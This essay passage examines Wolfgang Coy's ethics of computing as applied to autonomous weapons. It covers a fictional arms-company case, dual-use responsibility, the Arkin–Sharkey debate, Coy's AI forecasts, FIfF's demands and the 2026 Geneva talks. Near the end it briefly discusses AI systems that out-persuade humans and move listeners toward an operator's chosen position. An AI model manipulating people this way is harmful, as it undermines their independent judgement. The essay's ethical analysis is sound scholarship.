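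In his 2002 essay *Weder vollständig noch widerspruchsfrei* ("Neither complete nor free of contradiction"), Coy argued that critical judgement needs a university subject of its own. Some of his allies were less sure about keeping the subject separate. *Informatik*, Nake, Rolf and Siefkes's report on a 2001 workshop, observes that many people once active in the "diffuse" field of computing and society had moved to other specialities. At the workshop, Siefkes proposed renaming the field because "computing *and* society" suggests two separate things. He hoped it would then move from the margins of the discipline to its centre.

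By 2018 Coy was also asking for discussion in ordinary seminars and exercises. The two demands complement each other, since a separate subject trains people to lead such discussions, while exercises in other courses reach students who would never choose that subject. Where a degree has no compulsory course, the exercises are the only option left. Class and colleagues note that many computing degrees still lack one, and they advise teachers to fit a case into a course on software engineering or scientific methods.

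### A case from an arms company

One of the fifty cases, "Assistenzsystem als Killbot?" ("Assistance system as killbot?"), applies the method to military work. Constanze Kurz and Weber-Wulff wrote it for the column in 2018. Coy did not write the case, but he co-edited the book that reprints it.

Ansgar, a new graduate with student debts, works for a company that builds tracked vehicles with mounted defensive weapons. He and two older colleagues, Sabine and Ingo, have developed software that identifies objects in sensor images, even at night, and a soldier uses the result to decide whether to fire. Management now wants to connect the software directly to the firing mechanism, so that the weapon would fire by itself whenever the software recognised a target with very high probability and calculated that it was neither a civilian nor an animal.

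Sabine refuses at once and applies for a transfer to the civilian side of the company. Ingo can imagine continuing, because the software may protect civilians better than a soldier can in the dark, but he wants more research on when the weapon may fire. Ansgar finds them both old-fashioned and cannot see how a soldier at night could do better than their software.

Class and colleagues end the case with a list of questions. A group using Coy's steps might start with Ansgar's certainty. He relies on the software's excellent recognition rate, so somebody should ask where the team measured it and how anyone could test it in real combat. The group would then consider each party's interests. Ansgar needs the salary and has the weakest position of the three. Sabine would risk less by refusing than many engineers would, because the company has a civilian division. The management, which is not present,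 has an interest in selling the new version.

The discussion may also shift the question from Ansgar's comparison between software and soldiers to who may decide. All three wrote the program, and one of the printed questions is whether Ansgar may decide alone to develop it into an autonomous weapon. The three could agree to keep a soldier in control of the trigger until independent tests exist, or refuse together. A joint refusal would be harder for the company to ignore than Sabine's transfer, which leaves the work to Ansgar and Ingo.

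### Can dialogue cope with military work?

Ansgar's case is fictional, so any group can discuss it openly. Coy's method depends on an open description and on truthful answers about interests, but in a real arms project, secrecy would prevent the team from describing the specification to outsiders. He admits that disclosure is difficult but says it is necessary. Invented cases let engineers practise recognising conflicts before they meet one, but they help little once a conflict has arisen and the facts are classified. Article 9 would allow an engineer to go public in an exceptional case, but the GI could not protect that engineer from dismissal or prosecution.

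The people whom a weapon may kill are also missing from the discussion. Ansgar's case has no character who might be standing in front of the vehicle, so a class that divided the roles would still hear only from developers. Article 11 offers little help, because no arms company will consult enemy soldiers, or the civilians who live near them, about a weapon's design. Coy does not address this problem in his speech.

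In *Knowledge as a Weapon* (2023), a later case in the column, Trinitis and Frank describe Johanna, a graduate from a pacifist family who turns down a well-paid job with a maker of military drones. She then meets refugees from a country under attack, who tell her that better reconnaissance and defence technology would have spared people much suffering. A refugee from the attacking country joins them. His parents live near the border, where a drone has just killed a neighbour. Johanna goes home and rereads the offer in despair.

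Johanna's story also shows that dialogue can weaken a refusal, since the conversation leaves her unsure of a decision she had been certain about. Anyone who thinks her first decision was right will see this as a danger of the method, especially since Coy wants discussion to end in consensus and joint action. Parnas resigned from the SDI panel without waiting for its other members to agree with him. If he had sought common ground with them, he might have accepted a more modest programme.

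Coy's texts allow two replies. He says that the participants should find a consensus, but he does not say that each of them must wait for it before acting, and the guidelines he helped to revise call for individual courage even against a contract. He also says that dialogue needs a certain willingness on all sides. An employer who has already decided and only wants the staff to go along lacks that willingness, so an engineer has no duty to reach a consensus with the employer. Coy does not draw this conclusion himself, and he gives no rule for deciding when talking has gone on long enough.

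The lack of penalties seems to trouble him less. He says that the ethics group never meant the guidelines as Ten Commandments and wanted to encourage people to argue about conflicts. Even with the power to expel members, the GI could not expel Ansgar simply for building an autonomous weapon, because no article in the current guidelines expressly forbids it. The GI would first have to agree on a rule about weapons, and to do that its members would need to have the argument that Coy wants them to practise.

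## What does Coy say about autonomous weapons and ethics built into machines?

In his talk at FIfF's 2016 conference, "An den Enden der Informatik" ("At the ends of informatics"), Coy doubted that the developers of drone swarms could later credibly deny having played a part in their military use. He also rejected the idea that engineers could turn ethics into an algorithm. The summary in FIfF-Kommunikation is in the third person, so the exact wording may not be his. The talk is mostly about data centres, sensors and household gadgets, with only one paragraph on weapons.

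### Cars, drones and deniability

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the summary, Coy mentioned a "Future of Warfare" initiative with many ideas for such weapons, which work much like autonomous cars and are "only equipped differently" (translated). He added that computer scientists do not build drones for civilian use alone. Developers are delighted while their drones are small, unarmed models flying in beautiful formations, but Coy questioned whether they could later credibly claim to have had little to do with the technology's use in war.

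A self-driving car and an autonomous weapon both have to work out where they are, recognise objects in sensor data, predict how those objects will move and plan a path. But the weapon also has to tell one person from another, and the people it is looking for will try to deceive it. A car has to avoid everyone, so its engineers can make it brake whenever the software is unsure. Progress on cars therefore helps the armed forces with navigation and perception, but much less with telling a soldier from a civilian.

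Coy's remark is an argument about dual use. A developer builds something for a civilian purpose and knows, or could easily find out, that the armed forces can adapt it with modest changes. She therefore cannot say that the military use has nothing to do with her, even if she never wanted it.

But almost any technology meets these conditions. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Rüstung und Informatik* (2015), Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht describes all civilian technical innovations as a stimulus and a resource for arms technology. If he is right, someone who writes a compiler can foresee military use as surely as someone who programs a swarm, so foreseeability alone cannot distinguish them. Many philosophers also hold that people are less responsible for harm they merely foresee than for harm they intend, especially when someone else freely decides to cause it.

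A workable version of the argument must treat responsibility as a matter of degree, depending on how specific the foreseeable use is, how much the work contributes to it, and what the developer could have done about it. A researcher who accepts defence ministry funding to make drone swarms fly without satellite navigation bears far more responsibility than the author of the compiler they used.

A case from June 2025 lies between these two. Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones hidden in trucks, and the news site 404 Media reported that the drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that hobbyists had begun about eighteen years earlier. One of its creators said he could never have predicted this and had only wanted to make flying robots. His claim is believable for this particular attack, but anyone could have foreseen military use in general, because the United States was already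 flying armed drones over Afghanistan when the project began.

The creators might also admit their part and defend it, if they think Ukraine was right to attack the bombers. Coy's remark allows for this, because he questions only whether a denial would be credible. On this reading, responsibility means having to give an answer, which may be a good one. The summary does not include his view on whether a developer should then stop, restrict the licence, or carry on and speak up.

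### The airliner, the stadium and the two cars

Near the end of the talk, Coy discussed what he called "algorithmic ethics" for autonomous vehicles. He was appalled that television presented the question of computer-controlled systems as a choice between shooting down a full Boeing and risking that it lands in a full stadium. He was probably thinking of *Terror*, a courtroom drama that German public television had broadcast in October 2016. In the film, a human pilot, not a computer, shoots down a hijacked airliner on its way to a stadium, and viewers voted on whether to convict him.

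In Coy's other example, two cars from manufacturers in different parts of the world, each with its own built-in ethics, meet on the same road. He said, "We would probably not want to sit in these cars" (translated).

Coy's broadest claim is that ethics cannot be computed. The summary calls it indefensible to talk as if it could, but gives no argument. His later view that people have to settle ethical conflicts by discussion comes closest to one. Engineers can program a rule with moral content, such as never firing at a building on a list of hospitals, but before the program runs, people have already decided whether the rule is right and who should have a say in it. A critic could reply that software trained on many human judgements might predict what a group would conclude after discussion, but even a correct prediction would not mean that the group had agreed to anything.

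The airliner example supports a different claim, that a dilemma is the wrong place to start. Such puzzles rest on facts that nobody in the situation would know for certain, including that the plane will hit the stadium and that only two options remain. They also leave out every earlier decision that could have prevented the situation. Coy attacked the "short circuit" (translated) by which people who want the devices, and so have to think about the ethics of the devices' "decisions", conclude that the solutions must be algorithms. That does not follow, because a lower speed limit, a separate lane or a refusal to build the machine would also be solutions.

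The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view in 2017. It held that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, and that manufacturers should design vehicles to prevent such situations. It also thought that a general rule to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer influences, deliberately or not, what a car does when it cannot stop in time.

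The example of the two cars shows only that incompatible rules are dangerous. Suppose one car swerves to protect its passengers, the other swerves to spare a cyclist, and they collide. Two cars with identical programs could also collide if both steered into the same gap. The remedy is coordination. When two airliners come too close, their collision-avoidance systems exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Car makers could adopt a common standard as well, so the example does not show that ethics cannot be computed.

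The problem would be harder to solve for weapons because hostile armies keep their rules secret and have no reason to coordinate them. As far as the summary shows, Coy applied the example only to cars.

### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for building ethical rules into weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

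Arkin argues that a robot feels neither fear nor anger and does not have to shoot first to save itself. It could also combine information from many sensors quickly and report violations by the soldiers around it. He designed an "ethical governor", which checks every proposed attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks one. He does not promise that such robots would be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the standard.

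The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replies that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. The governor can only check a description of the scene produced by other software. If that software labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the attack passes the check. The laws of war also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. Better image recognition reduces labelling errors but does not resolve the problem of proportionality, because it cannot determine how many civilian lives destroying a bridge is worth.

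In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it would be unfair to blame a programmer or commander who could not have predicted it, and pointless to punish the machine. Defenders of such weapons answer that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk. This answer works when the commander was reckless, but less well when the weapon had passed every test before it killed a busload of civilians.

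Arkin also compares ideal robots with real soldiers, but these are not an army's only options. If the governor works, engineers could fit it to a weapon that a soldier fires, which would keep a person in charge and still block some unlawful shots. Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove people who can refuse a criminal order, and a government that wanted a massacre would only need to change the robots' constraints.

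Coy is not known to have replied to Arkin. Coy's claim that ethics cannot be computed would not be enough to refute Arkin, because Arkin's governor only has to apply rules that states have already agreed on, not work out what is right. Coy's 1992 statement that machines "bear no responsibility" (translated) is a stronger objection.

### How Coy's forecasts about AI have fared

The statement comes from a talk at a September 1992 symposium of the Association of German Engineers. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Cremers, Seetzen and Wachsmuth (1994) published a version that Coy had approved. He considered it trivial that machines can perform some intelligent tasks, since a thermostat controls the heating better than a caretaker. But he said that thermostats do not think, and that machines cannot mean "I" even when they can say it. He blamed belief in machine intelligence on a human habit of finding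 meaning everywhere, which also leads people to curse a bucket they have tripped over.

Coy then predicted that no more AI centres would open, that existing ones would turn into ordinary computer science institutes or disappear, and that in thirty years AI would be no more than a nostalgic memory. The thirty years ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was more accurate in claiming that networked media would change the world more than AI, which was a fair description of the next two decades.

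In the same talk, nine years before his radio discussion in Bremen, Coy said that the Gulf War had documented the computer's potential "impressively and macabrely" (translated), but as the basis of new media, not of AI. R. Haberbeck of the computer company Siemens Nixdorf disagreed at the same symposium, arguing that the United States could not have fought the war as it did without the work of AI researchers. Otthein Herzog, a computer scientist at Bremen, said one reason people were calling AI dead was that nobody calls a method AI any more once a product uses it successfully.

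Coy had already dismissed the hope of building thinking machines before this talk, in his book *Industrieroboter* (1985). In his 2018 speech for FIfF, Kreowski said the book deserved to be compulsory reading because people were again justifying AI research with absurd goals.

By 2016 Coy was more cautious. FIfF-Kommunikation reports that he was impressed that programs could beat people at chess and Go, and fascinated that Google's own developers could not explain why their translation service had improved so much. But he thought it a great exaggeration to claim that neural networks trained on large amounts of data would give reliable predictions and make theories obsolete. Earlier in the talk he had used the weather to show how vague predictions from big data remain, since forecasts still changed by the hour despite decades of added computers and sensors. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast,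 a neural network trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of the measures tested, up to ten days ahead. Coy had underestimated how well neural networks could predict, but he was right that they would not make theories obsolete, since physical models had helped to produce GraphCast's training data.

In his 2018 speech, Coy mentioned a new system that collected arguments through a search engine and arranged them around controversial positions. He called the idea "sick" and said, "That will not work!" (both translated). He also doubted that machine learning could help when developers and customers misunderstand each other.

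This has failed as a technical forecast. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Machines have also become good at proof, which Coy regarded as reasoning that one person can do alone. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

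These results count less against Coy's aim for discussion, which was for people with different interests to correct each other and then act together. A persuasive system moves listeners towards whatever position its operator has chosen, which may leave the group no wiser. Coy's demand that speakers disclose their interests becomes more pressing when one speaker is a program following someone else's instructions.

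Several of Coy's moral arguments do not depend on how capable AI becomes, unlike arguments that rely on machines being incompetent, which weaken as machines improve. Developers have to answer for uses they could foresee, and better AI extends this duty because more civilian software becomes useful in weapons. Nobody is obliged to solve a device's ethical problems with an algorithm just because someone wants the device. People also still have to decide whether to use a weapon and answer for the deaths, however well it chooses its targets. Someone who regarded machines as persons might dispute this last argument, but a machine's skill at persuasion or proof would not be enough to show that it is a person.

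### FIfF's demands since 2015

FIfF has gone much further than Coy's known statements. In 2015 its Cyberpeace campaign appealed to the German government and parliament to give up offensive cyber operations, never develop or use cyberweapons, and work for a worldwide ban. In the appeal, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, the campaign argues that nobody can control such weapons because making, testing and storing them leaves no physical traces, and so there is no basis for arms-control agreements. The lack of traces would also make the ban FIfF wants very hard to verify.

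In 2021 the association devoted the thematic section of a journal issue to AI in war. In their editorial, *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg*, Kreowski and Lye (2021) recall the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon spent at least 500 million dollars between 1983 and 1992. The initiative was meant to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle-management system for the navy and autonomous vehicles for the army. The Pentagon cut its budget at the end of the 1980s for lack of success, but usable systems of all three kinds now exist. Kreowski and Lye conclude that breakthroughs usually take much longer than people expect. When Coy spoke in 1992, just after those cuts, he expected the whole field to fade away.

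Kreowski and Lye also doubt that AI can plan a war, because war, unlike chess, does not follow formal rules. This may be true of a whole war, but an autonomous weapon has a much narrower task. The thematic section closes with an appeal by computer scientists, several of them FIfF members, against arming the German forces' drones and for outlawing lethal autonomous weapons. They feared that the next government would abandon the policy of keeping the drones unarmed, and in April 2022 parliamentary committees approved weapons for the drones. Coy wrote none of the articles in the section.

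For its 40th anniversary the association published a peace memorandum, FIfF's *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*. Its demands include:

- a ban on lethal drones and autonomous weapons;
- a moratorium on AI in military systems;
- an end to the further development of military reconnaissance, surveillance and decision-support systems;
- the classification of "targeted" killing with the support of AI as a war crime.

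FIfF also rejects every weapon for which nobody can clearly assign responsibility. This demand is the closest to Coy's view of machines, and it would apply even to weapons that worked perfectly. The demand about reconnaissance is harder to defend, because governments use reconnaissance satellites to check that others are keeping to arms treaties. The memorandum condemns Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine but does not explain how Ukraine should defend itself without armed drones. Coy sat on FIfF's advisory board in early 2017, but this does not show that he supports each of these demands.

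### The talks in Geneva

A binding international ban is not close. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

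The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legal rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide what it will contain or whether it will be binding. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.
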